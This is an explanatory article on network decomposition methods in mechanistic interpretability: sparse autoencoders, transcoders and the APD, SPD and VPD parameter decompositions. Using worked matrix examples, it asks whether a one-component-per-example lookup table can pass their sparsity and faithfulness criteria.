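# Sparse decompositions of neural networks: when one component per example passes the test, and which tests rule it out

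## What a network decomposition is and what it is asked to satisfy

A network decomposition splits a trained neural network into parts that a person can study one at a time. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Training produces large tables of unlabelled numbers rather than a written algorithm, and the obvious units in those tables do not always match the steps of the computation.

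### Weights, activations and neurons

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer has weights (or parameters), which are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that pass through the layers on a particular input. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, compares activations to a program's runtime variables and weights to its source code. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations that reach it and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

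Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number $x$:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

At $x = 3$ the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0; at $x = -3$ the outputs are swapped. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this pair as a test case. The pair is convenient because we know how the network works. Its parts are the two neurons.

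Larger networks looked much harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers found many others with no single meaning. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, which causes small interference between features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that had to pass its inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than inputs. When only a few inputs were active at a time, the network could represent more inputs than the layer had dimensions.

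Researchers now openly disagree about how much of this happens in real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known examples, and that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour that both images share. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they write, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. If that holds up, the case for abandoning neurons is weaker than it seemed. Most current tools nonetheless use units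 other than neurons, so those are the tools that need to be evaluated.

### Splitting the activations or splitting the weights

A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) sets out the usual steps. An encoder turns the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, one for each entry in a large dictionary. A cut-off keeps the few largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining entry's direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to look for the directions that superposition predicts.

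A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it stands in for a piece of the network. It reads what goes into a layer and predicts what comes out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate the MLP, the block of neurons inside each layer of a language model:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

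The transcoder has many more units than the MLP has neurons. Training penalises the squared difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the MLP's output. It also penalises the total activation of the units, which pushes most units to zero on any given input.

Transcoders were attractive because they can show how features connect across inputs. With sparse autoencoders, an experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames activate it too. The connection between two transcoder features splits into a factor that varies with the input (how active the earlier feature is) and a fixed factor that depends only on the transcoders' weights. A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea by writing to later layers as well.

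Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that should add up to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for mechanisms in the space of weights because training encodes them there. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they form a single direction in the space of weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output when the network uses the fact, while setting them to zero along it should make no difference on any other input.

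Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the method of the same name (SPD) that June, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). APD needs a great deal of memory because each of its components is a full-length vector, as large as the whole network. SPD and VPD use subcomponents instead. A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, $\vec{U}\vec{V}^\top$, inside a single weight matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $\vec{V}$ and outputs $\vec{U}$ scaled by the result. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so SPD and VPD can handle superposition.

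Any mixture of parameter components is a possible setting of the original network's weights. But a transcoder has a different architecture from the layer it replaces, usually a much wider one, so it may compute functions that the layer could not compute with any weights.

### Reconstruction error against L0

Researchers score both families in nearly the same way. They count the components active on each input and average the count over a dataset, which gives L0. They also measure how far the reconstruction departs from the original. For activations, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the mean squared error and the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A more demanding check is to put the reconstruction back into the network and measure the rise in its loss, which shows how much worse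 it predicts the next piece of text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for autoencoders with an L0 of 80 and 160, and notes that the activation-level measure does not reflect the damage an error does downstream. At the same L0, the decomposition with lower error counts as better.

The VPD report gives an example of such a score for weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use. An average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, were active at each position in the text. With only the active subcomponents left in place, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training compute. Because a small increase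 in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability, it helps to convert these scores to training compute.

L0 is also awkward to compare across methods, because the components it counts differ in size. A unit in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, while a VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD did better than the transcoders on all three. But VPD had been trained on the network's final output, and the transcoders on each layer's activations. When the researchers trained and evaluated both methods on a matched range of objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though its performance still dropped less than the transcoders' when the training and evaluation objectives differed.

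The argument for preferring a decomposition with a low L0 assumes that networks do not use all their neurons and weights on every input. The absolute-value network, for example, has one idle neuron whenever $x$ is not zero. In larger networks, weights are idle when the activations are zero along the directions those weights read, or when a ReLU outputs zero. If every part of a network did the same work on every input, there would be no separate parts to find. So if a network has real parts, it should use only a few of them on each input.

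Even if a network's real parts are sparse in use, it doesn't follow that parts which are sparse in use are real, and that claim needs its own defence. Braun and colleagues list, among the weaknesses of sparse dictionaries, that sparsity may be a poor stand-in for interpretability when a method maximizes it. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for getting the mechanism right.

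### The four requirements

The VPD report accordingly asks for more than a good score. It treats a set of parameter components as strong candidates for the network's mechanisms if they have four properties:

- *Parameter faithfulness*: the components sum to the network's weights.
- *Minimality*: on any particular input, the network needs as few of the components as possible to compute its output.
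- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: every subset of components that includes the needed ones is enough to compute the output. It must not matter which of the unneeded components stay in and which go.
- *Simplicity*: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

The absolute-value network illustrates all four requirements. Let component A be the weights into and out of the first neuron, and component B those of the second. They sum to the whole network. At $x = 3$ only A is needed. The output is still 3 whether B is removed, has its weights halved or is left alone, because B's neuron gives zero in every case. Each component contains a single neuron, and it is hard to see how either could be simpler.

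The other three properties are worthless without simplicity. If the entire network is treated as one component, that component sums to the weights, every input needs only that component, and there are no unneeded components whose removal could do harm. L0 is 1 and the error is zero, but the network has not been broken into parts. A neuron-by-neuron description has the opposite problem. As Braun and colleagues note, it is perfectly accurate but far too long. Simplicity is also the hardest of the four properties to define. Requiring rank one limits complexity, but two unrelated circuits can sometimes share a rank-one matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

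APD required the components to sum to the weights, as few of them as possible to be used on each input, and each one to have as low a rank and span as few layers as possible. SPD kept these three requirements, meeting the third largely by building everything from rank-one pieces. It also required the output to stay about the same when random amounts of the components the input did not need were removed. SPD therefore already included the fourth property in its definition of an unneeded component, before the VPD report named it separately. In the older papers, "faithfulness" means parameter faithfulness only.

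### Causal importance and the network that predicts it

Two of the four requirements depend on knowing which components an input needs. SPD and VPD express this as causal importance, a value between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. The value is based on ablation, which means removing a component, wholly or partly, and then running the network. If a subcomponent's importance is 0, removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged, and if its importance is 1, removing even part of it should change the output.

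A subcomponent can respond strongly to the activations at its own layer and still be unimportant if later layers cancel its effect. In VPD, then, L0 counts the subcomponents that matter to the output, whereas in a sparse autoencoder it counts the dictionary entries that respond.

Measuring causal importance directly would require a separate run for every combination of removals, and partial removals make the number of combinations infinite. Both methods therefore train a second network to predict it. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each SPD subcomponent its own tiny predictor, whose only input is a single number measuring how far the activations point along the direction that the subcomponent reads. VPD replaced these predictors with a single transformer (the architecture behind language models), which takes in the activations from every decomposed matrix at every position and returns an importance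 for every subcomponent. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the transformer as predicting the minimum number of subcomponents that reproduce the model's behaviour on a prompt.

During training, the reconstruction error pushes the predicted importances up when removing a subcomponent damages the output. A penalty on the sum of $|g|^p$, where $g$ is a predicted importance and $p$ is a positive constant, pushes them down. Without the penalty, the predictor could avoid any reconstruction error by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input.

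So the figure of 205 active subcomponents is a count of predictions, and it is only as accurate as the predictor. VPD's predictor has eight layers of width 2,048, with roughly 400 million weights in those layers alone, compared with 67 million in the whole model under study. It uses the text on both sides of a position, while the language model uses only the text up to that position. The predictor computes none of the output and only selects which subcomponents stay, but a predictor this large could in principle select them by recognising the passage. Part of the apparent structure in the components would then actually be in the predictor.

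### Modelling a representation and modelling a computation

Olah, who works on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in August 2025 that the field had underestimated what changed when it moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder models a representation, and its features are directions used to describe the activations. If each feature has one clear meaning and together they account for the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain. They may be useless for following the computation, but they are unlikely to mislead anyone about the contents.

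A transcoder models a computation, and there the risk is of another kind. Different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps. In the same way, a sparse model can have readable features and a low error on its training data while it reaches the outputs by another mechanism. The absolute value again gives a small case. Consider

$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(10 - x) - 10$$

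For every $x$ up to 10 this equals $|x|$ exactly. At $x = 12$ it gives 14. Someone who tested it only on numbers between −1 and 1 would find no error, but would misunderstand how the original network works and wrongly predict its output for larger numbers.

Here sparsity would favor the true network, which uses one neuron at $x = 3$ while the impostor uses both of its neurons. Olah reports that transcoders trained on the absolute value find the true pair by default. A transcoder can depart only so far from the network's computation, he argues, because it has to match the network's real activations after each step. But he also constructs a case in which it departs from that computation anyway, and he asks readers to treat the note as preliminary.

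Parameter decomposition falls on the computation side of this distinction. Its components have the same form as the network's weights, but that doesn't guarantee that they describe how the network computes. A method that keeps a different subset of components for each input is in effect running a different network on each input, and the usual score doesn't require that network to compute its outputs the way the original does. Braun and colleagues recognized this problem in APD, and in some experiments they also trained the hidden activations to match, because otherwise the method might learn to produce the same outputs by different computations. In the extreme case, a lookup-table decomposition has a separate component for every training example. Its L0 is 1 and its error on the training data is zero, so anyone who judges a decomposition by those two numbers has to ask whether they show how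 the network computes or only that something else can produce the same outputs.

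## Trying to pass the criteria with one component per example

We can build a lookup-table decomposition from the training inputs and the network's output on each, if we are allowed as many components as there are inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this hypothetical decomposition in the discussion section of the VPD report to explain why they ask for more than a good score.

### Building the lookup table

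For one training input $x$, we can make up a low-rank component $\theta_x$. The only condition is that a network with weights $\theta_x$ must give the same output on $x$ as the original network with its full weights $\theta$.

$$f(x\,|\,\theta_x) = f(x\,|\,\theta)$$

Next, we set the causal importance of $\theta_x$ to 1 on $x$ and to 0 on every other input. We do the same for every other training input, using a separate component for each. Each training input then has exactly one important component, which reproduces the output on that input when all the other components are removed.

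These components almost certainly don't sum to the network's weights yet, because nobody chose them with the weights in mind. One more component fixes that:

$$\theta_{\text{leftover}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x$$

The leftover component has importance 0 on every input, so it is never used when the network runs on its important components alone. Its only purpose is to make the components add up to the required total. VPD already has a remainder for this, which the report calls the Δ-component, but training penalises large remainders. If the leftover component absorbs the difference instead, the remainder and its penalty are both zero.

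The lookup table does well on the four requirements. Its components sum to the weights. Its L0 is 1, the lowest possible value on any input that needs some of the weights. Simplicity is usually measured by rank, and each $\theta_x$ can have a low rank. VPD also penalizes components that are often important, but these rarely are. On mechanistic faithfulness, the table passes the joint ablation test exactly but fails the any-subset ablation test, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues insist on the any-subset test.

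But we learn nothing from the table about how the network works. Constructing $\theta_x$ requires only the network's outputs, so two networks that reach the same outputs by different algorithms could have identical per-example components. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that they never had to refer to the model's internals. The leftover component does require the network's weights, but we can subtract from them without understanding them. The table only lists which output goes with which input, which we already knew.

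### A worked example with a two-by-two matrix

Consider a network that consists of a single matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network doubles the first coordinate of its input and quadruples the second. The dataset contains three inputs, $a = (1,0)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (1,-1)$, which the network maps to $(2,0)$, $(2,4)$ and $(2,-4)$.

For a single matrix there is a formula for the per-example component:

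$$\theta_x = \frac{(Mx)\,x^\top}{|x|^2}$$

This component measures how far an incoming vector points along $x$ and outputs the known answer, $Mx$, in that proportion. When the incoming vector is $x$ itself, the proportion is 1 and the output is exactly $Mx$. The formula gives

$$\theta_a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

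To check $b$, apply $\theta_b$ to $(1,1)$. The first row gives $1+1=2$ and the second gives $2+2=4$, as required. The three components sum to a matrix with 4 in both diagonal places, so the leftover is

$$\theta_{\text{leftover}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sensible way to split $M$ is to have one component per coordinate:

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

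Input $a$ needs only $P_1$, because its second coordinate is zero. Inputs $b$ and $c$ need both components. The mean L0 of the sensible split is therefore $(1+2+2)/3$, or about 1.67, while the mean L0 of the lookup table is 1. Both have zero error, so the lookup table does better on the usual score.

That choice would mislead them about $M$. In $\theta_b$, the first output depends equally on both input coordinates, whereas in $M$ it doesn't depend on the second coordinate at all. The component $\theta_a$ is the same matrix as $P_1$, so the lookup table does contain one of the sensible components. But its importance values are wrong, because it is marked as needed only on $a$, although $M$ doubles the first coordinate on all three inputs.

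Because $b$ and $c$ are perpendicular, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c$ already sum to $M$, and the leftover only cancels $\theta_a$. If we discard both $\theta_a$ and the leftover, we have a two-component split of $M$ along the diagonals. Inputs $b$ and $c$ need one component each and $a$ needs both, so the mean L0 is 1.33. This is also lower than for the sensible split, and there is no padding. The diagonal split is hard to call wrong for a purely linear network, but its advantage comes from two of the three inputs lying on the diagonals. With more inputs like $a$, the sensible split would have the lower mean L0. So L0 depends on the choice of dataset as well as on the network, even without padding.

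The formula also extends to deep networks, one matrix at a time. If $h$ is the activation that arrives at a weight matrix $W$, then $(Wh)h^\top/|h|^2$ maps $h$ to exactly $Wh$, so every later layer receives the same input as before. In VPD's language model, this would give 24 active subcomponents at each position in the text, one for each decomposed matrix, with no rise in loss. The trained decomposition used 205, and its loss did rise. This version requires the network's hidden activations as well as its outputs, so it also passes the extra check in some of Braun and colleagues' APD experiments that the hidden activations match, even though it doesn't show how $W$ is organised.

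### The whole network as one component

The opposite trivial solution is to keep $M$ in one piece, which meets every requirement except simplicity. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop APD, gave this solution as the reason for requiring simple components when Filan interviewed him in *41*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP.

APD measures simplicity by adding up the ranks of the components in use on an input. Here is how that measure treats the four ways of splitting $M$, all of which sum to $M$ and have zero error:

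| Decomposition | Components | Mean L0 | Mean rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sensible split | 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Diagonal split | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Lookup table | 3 and a leftover | 1 | 1 |

The rank measure correctly places the whole matrix last, but it places the lookup table first. A rank penalty discourages large components, and a component that only has to work on one example can be very small. APD counts only active components, so the leftover component adds nothing to the penalty. In a bigger network, the leftover could have full rank in every layer without being penalized.

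A one-component answer is sometimes correct. Sharkey told Filan that in networks trained on group multiplication or modular addition, every mechanism may be active all the time, in which case APD would return the original network. He was willing to accept that result. In the forum thread *paper stochastic parameter decomposition*, a reader complained that SPD does little more than return a whole linear transformation. A member of the SPD team replied that they want this result when the network really applies one linear transformation to everything, and added that SPD will usually find many subcomponents if the matrix is followed by a nonlinearity that is not always active.

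So when a method returns a single component, we should ask whether some inputs need only part of it. In our example, $a$ doesn't use the second coordinate, and $M$ can be split. If every input used both coordinates in varying proportions, it would be much less clear that splitting $M$ gains anything.

### One dictionary entry per input

The same trick is easier with a sparse autoencoder, because there are no weights for the dictionary to sum to. Suppose the dataset produces activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ at some layer. Make a dictionary with $N$ entries, and give entry $i$ the direction of the $i$-th activation:

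$$u_i = \frac{h_i}{|h_i|}$$

Let the encoder measure how far the current activation points along each of these directions, and the cut-off keep only the largest value. On $h_i$, entry $i$ has the value $|h_i|$. Every other entry has the value $|h_i|$ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is smaller unless the directions are identical. The cut-off therefore keeps entry $i$, and the decoder multiplies $u_i$ by $|h_i|$, which gives $h_i$ exactly. The L0 is 1, the mean squared error is zero, and the network's loss does not change when the reconstructions replace the activations.

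To turn this into a transcoder, keep the encoder and replace each direction in the decoder with the MLP's output on $h_i$, divided by $|h_i|$. Provided that no two activations point in exactly the same direction, the transcoder reproduces the MLP perfectly on the whole dataset. Olah's distinction between representations and computations matters here. The autoencoder is useless, but what it reports about the activations is true. The transcoder gives a false account of a computation, since the MLP has no unit for each input. (Something like it can arise in practice: the unfaithful transcoder in Olah's note learns a unit for a single repeated example.)

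There are many intermediate stages between a genuine dictionary and a lookup table. In the forum discussion under the announcement of APD by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, a member of the APD team considered a transcoder trained on a plain linear transformation. The larger the transcoder's dictionary, the sparser its approximation becomes, with no upper limit. On a finite dataset, this process ends with one entry per input. The team member expected APD to behave better and learn one component for the whole transformation, however many components were available, because a larger set could not sum to the original weights.

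That last argument fails because of the leftover component. Our $M$ is a linear transformation, and the lookup table splits it into three per-example components, which still sum to $M$ once the leftover is added. If APD does avoid the lookup table, the reason must be something other than the requirement that the components sum to $M$.

### Which published criteria accept them

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are usually judged by whether they have both low L0 and low error, and all of these trivial solutions do. APD is harder to classify because its definition of an unneeded component is stricter than the procedure that approximates it.

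APD defines a component as inactive only if the output stays the same along every path from all components switched on to only the active ones on. The lookup table does not meet this condition. Checking the condition directly would take too many runs, so Braun and colleagues estimated each component's influence from gradients, kept the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and trained those to reproduce the output. For a single matrix, their estimate is proportional to the length of the component's output, $|P_c x|$.

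Our lookup table happens to fail on one input because of this. On $a$, the component $\theta_a$ has an output of length 2, while $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c$ have outputs of length $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. With $k=1$, APD would run $a$ on one of the wrong components and get $(1,2)$ or $(1,-2)$ instead of $(2,0)$. SPD's predictors would also have trouble with $a$, because each receives only the projection of the input onto the direction its subcomponent reads. For $\theta_a$ that projection is 1 on all three inputs, so the predictor cannot mark the component as important only on $a$.

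Neither obstacle amounts to much, however, because a component that only has to be right on one input leaves plenty of room for adjustment. Consider these instead:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.5 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{leftover} \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

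The four matrices sum to $M$. On its own input, each of the first three gives the right output and has the highest influence estimate. The projections now differ from one input to the next, so a small predictor could tell the three inputs apart. APD's experiments ranked the estimates across a batch of inputs, and under that rule the component for $a$ would still not be selected, but only because $a$ is short. Replacing $a$ with $(2,0)$ fixes this. VPD's predictor receives all the activations, so it would not need the adjusted version.

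SPD and VPD instead exclude the lookup table because they also run the network with unneeded components partly present, a step that APD's training lacked. Filan asked Sharkey why APD doesn't train components to matter less on the inputs where it drops them. Sharkey thought this might be useful and did not recall trying it, although his team had tried a version that penalised every component's influence.

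Switching on every component at once doesn't expose a lookup table. In the Apollo Research thread, a reader compared APD to mixture-of-experts models, in which a gate sends each input to a few of many blocks. The reply was that such a model would probably break if all its blocks ran at once, whereas all of APD's components can stay on. A lookup table's components can all stay on too, because the leftover makes the sum equal to $M$. With one component on, the output is correct by construction, so the problem appears only when several components, but not all, are on.

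### What training finds

Training may not find the decomposition with the best score. Filan asked Sharkey about a milder form of the problem. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5, and another uses 2, 4 and 6. APD counts three components for each input, so it doesn't penalize using six in total, even if three shared components could have served both inputs. Sharkey replied that they do want to keep the total small, and that averaging the training steps over many inputs should favour sharing. Filan could not see how the method rewards sharing, since APD selects the top components for each input separately.

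They settled on the explanation that both sets of components are trained to imitate the same parts of the same network, so the sets should gradually merge. This is plausible when $k$ is high enough for the real parts to reproduce the output. With $k=1$, the sensible split of $M$ cannot reproduce $b$ ($P_2$ alone gives $(0,4)$), but a lookup table can, so training would tend to favour the table. Bushnaq and colleagues noted in the SPD paper that APD struggles to find the best components when $k$ is too high or too low. Sharkey said that for the toy models, his team searched for values of $k$ that recovered mechanisms they already knew. This method can't be used on a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

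So far the main safeguard against a lookup table has probably been a shortage of components. Sharkey expected APD to need somewhat more components than there are real mechanisms, perhaps twice as many but certainly not close to a hundred times as many. VPD has 38,912 subcomponents, or about 1,600 per weight matrix. A lookup table needs roughly one subcomponent per matrix for every position in the text, so 1,600 would cover about three passages of 512 tokens. A single evaluation batch in the VPD report has 128 such passages.

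On average, the trained decomposition does not resemble a lookup table. If 205 of 9,972 subcomponents are active at a typical position, then the average subcomponent is active at about 1,350 of the 65,536 positions in that batch. Some subcomponents could still be very specialised, because the report counts a subcomponent as in use if its mean importance exceeds one in a million. But Bushnaq and colleagues noticed the opposite failure, in which some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed along the direction they read or against it. APD's toy experiments also showed some mixing of mechanisms, which its developers suspected was due to the fixed $k$.

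This protection is weaker when the dataset is small. With a few hundred short prompts and thousands of components available for each matrix, the method has enough room to store a large part of the dataset. A very low L0 is then as much a reason for suspicion as for confidence, and the first number to compare it with is the count of distinct positions in the data.

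## Checking that the components add up to the network's weights

Braun and colleagues train APD's components for parameter faithfulness by penalising the mean squared difference between their sum and the network's weights. They point out that this is stricter than matching the network's behaviour. Components that sum to the weights must behave like the network when all of them are on, but other weights can produce the same behaviour. In the absolute-value network, for instance, we can double the weight into a neuron and halve the weight out of it without changing the output for any $x$. Components built from the altered weights would compute the same function but would not sum to the network's weights.

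### What the requirement rules out

The requirement mainly excludes replacement models with more capacity than the part they replace. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, show how close such a model can come to a parameter decomposition. They rewrite a transcoder as a set of rank-one matrices, with a cut-off that determines which of them are on. One of their test cases is a 768 by 3,072 matrix in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The matrix has about 2.4 million weights, while their 24,576 components contain about 94 million numbers. On average, 32 components are on at each position in the text.

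Those components don't have to sum to the original matrix. The 32 that are on must give the right output together, but components that are never on together don't have to be consistent with one another. Switching on all 24,576 would probably give a much larger matrix than the original. Requiring the components to sum to the original matrix prevents this. It also stops a method from leaving out the weights it fails to explain, since every weight has to end up in some component.

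Still, the requirement supplies only one equation per weight. With 2.4 million equations and 94 million unknowns, many sets of components can satisfy it, including ones unrelated to how the network works. A lookup table satisfies it by adding a leftover component equal to the difference between the network's weights and the sum of its other components. If a method allows only rank-one pieces, the leftover may have to be split into several, but a matrix whose shorter side is 768 never needs more than 768. VPD had about 1,600 subcomponents per matrix, which would leave more than 800 for memorised examples.

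We might try to catch the trick by discarding every component that is never important and asking the rest to sum to the weights. This does catch the table we first built for the two-by-two matrix $M$, but it misses another one:

$$\theta_a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

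Each component gives the right output on its own input, and the three sum exactly to $M$. This version depends on $\theta_a$ having rank two, which is allowed in APD but not for VPD's subcomponents.

### The Δ-component in VPD

VPD has an official leftover for each weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c \vec{U}_c\vec{V}_c^\top$$

Because of this definition, the subcomponents and $\Delta$ always sum to $W$, even if we pick the subcomponents at random, so the equation is no evidence for a decomposition. The important check is how much of the network ends up in $\Delta$.

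Bushnaq and colleagues keep $\Delta$ small in two ways. They fix its causal importance at 0 on every input, so its mask can take any value between 0 and 1 in an ablated run. If $\Delta$ contained weights that the model needed, runs without it would perform badly, and training would move those weights into the subcomponents. They also penalise its squared size, which covers weights that don't affect the model's output on the training text and that ablation alone would never detect.

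With every subcomponent on and $\Delta$ removed, the language model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had already reached 2.72 after 82% of its training compute, so $\Delta$ isn't quite empty. The run also includes the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that are almost never important. These could contain leftover weights not counted in $\Delta$, and the size penalty doesn't apply to them. It would be useful to repeat the run with these subcomponents removed as well.

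A correct sum can also hide errors in the individual components. Braun and colleagues tested APD on the toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions. The components summed to the network's weight matrix, and each one pointed in almost exactly the right direction (the mean cosine similarity was 0.998). But their average length was only 89% of the correct length. They suspect that the missing weight was spread across the other components, so that each contained small amounts of the others' mechanisms.

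### A matrix whose natural parts sum to too much

The requirement may also be too strong. Stefan Heimersheim, who helped develop APD, gives the example of a network that uses superposition to represent three features in a plane and passes them through the matrix $5I$, which multiplies every vector by 5. The features lie at 120 degrees to one another:

$$v_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 0.866 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ -0.866 \end{pmatrix}$$

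The natural split has one rank-one component for each feature, $5v_iv_i^\top$, which multiplies that feature by 5. But the three components sum to $7.5I$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -2.17 \\ -2.17 & 3.75 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 2.17 \\ 2.17 & 3.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 7.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The excess comes from overlap between the components. When the input is $v_1$, its own component outputs $5v_1$. The components for $v_2$ and $v_3$ also respond, because $v_1$ isn't perpendicular to either vector, and together they add $2.5v_1$. Shrinking all three components by a third would correct the sum, but each one alone would then multiply its feature by 3.33 instead of 5.

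Heimersheim could not find another split by feature that works, and none exists. If a rank-one matrix sends $v_i$ to $5v_i$, its diagonal entries must sum to 5, whatever it does to other vectors. The diagonal entries of three such matrices sum to 15, but those of $5I$ sum to 10, so the three matrices can't add up to $5I$. Essentially the same argument shows that three rank-one per-example components can't sum to $M$. So the requirement doesn't distinguish three real features from three memorised examples. Both fail it when there is no leftover and pass it when there is one (here, $-2.5I$).

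Heimersheim himself thinks $5I$ should count as a single component, which APD's criteria also favour. The matrix multiplies every vector in the plane by 5. The three features are a property of the activations that reach it, and the matrix would be the same if there were thirty. Lucius Bushnaq, lead author of the SPD and VPD papers, gave him an argument based on information. If the plane contained $10^8$ feature directions, a list of $10^8$ components would take vastly more bits to write down than the matrix itself, which has four entries.

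This reply is convincing for a matrix with only linear steps around it, but a nonlinearity can change the answer, as the toy model of superposition shows. Braun and colleagues split the model's first matrix into its five columns, one for each feature. The columns overlap in the plane but still sum to the matrix exactly, because each feature has its own input coordinate. Superposition alone therefore doesn't break the sum. At the output, the components respond to one another's features, but a ReLU removes most of the interference. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues placed an identity matrix between the two steps, and SPD split that matrix into two subcomponents, both active on every input, rather than five.

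### Weight linearity

Heimersheim separates two demands that are easy to run together. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. The weaker demand is that every ablation of the decomposition corresponds to some change of the original weights. There must be weights $\theta_{AB}$ for the network without C, weights $\theta_A$ for the network with A alone, and so on. The stronger demand, full weight linearity, is that these weights add:

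$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB} + \theta_C = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C$$

Removing C then means subtracting the same $\theta_C$, whichever other components are present. APD, SPD and VPD all assume this, because they build every ablated network from fixed components.

Splitting $5I$ by feature fails even the weaker requirement. Suppose we want to remove $v_1$ and keep the other two features unchanged. Since $v_1 = -(v_2 + v_3)$, any matrix that sends $v_2$ to $5v_2$ and $v_3$ to $5v_3$ must also send $v_1$ to $5v_1$, so no change to the weights can remove only $v_1$. This is arguably a better reason to call the matrix one component than the number of bits, because it doesn't depend on how we measure description length.

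A contrived network can meet the weaker requirement without being linear in its weights. Suppose it multiplies its input $x$ by the same weight $w$ twice, so that the output is $w^2x$, and two mechanisms each contribute $x$ to that output. The weight is $\sqrt{2}$ with both mechanisms, 1 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Every ablation corresponds to a weight, but the weights for the two individual mechanisms add up to 2, not to the full network's weight of $\sqrt{2}$.

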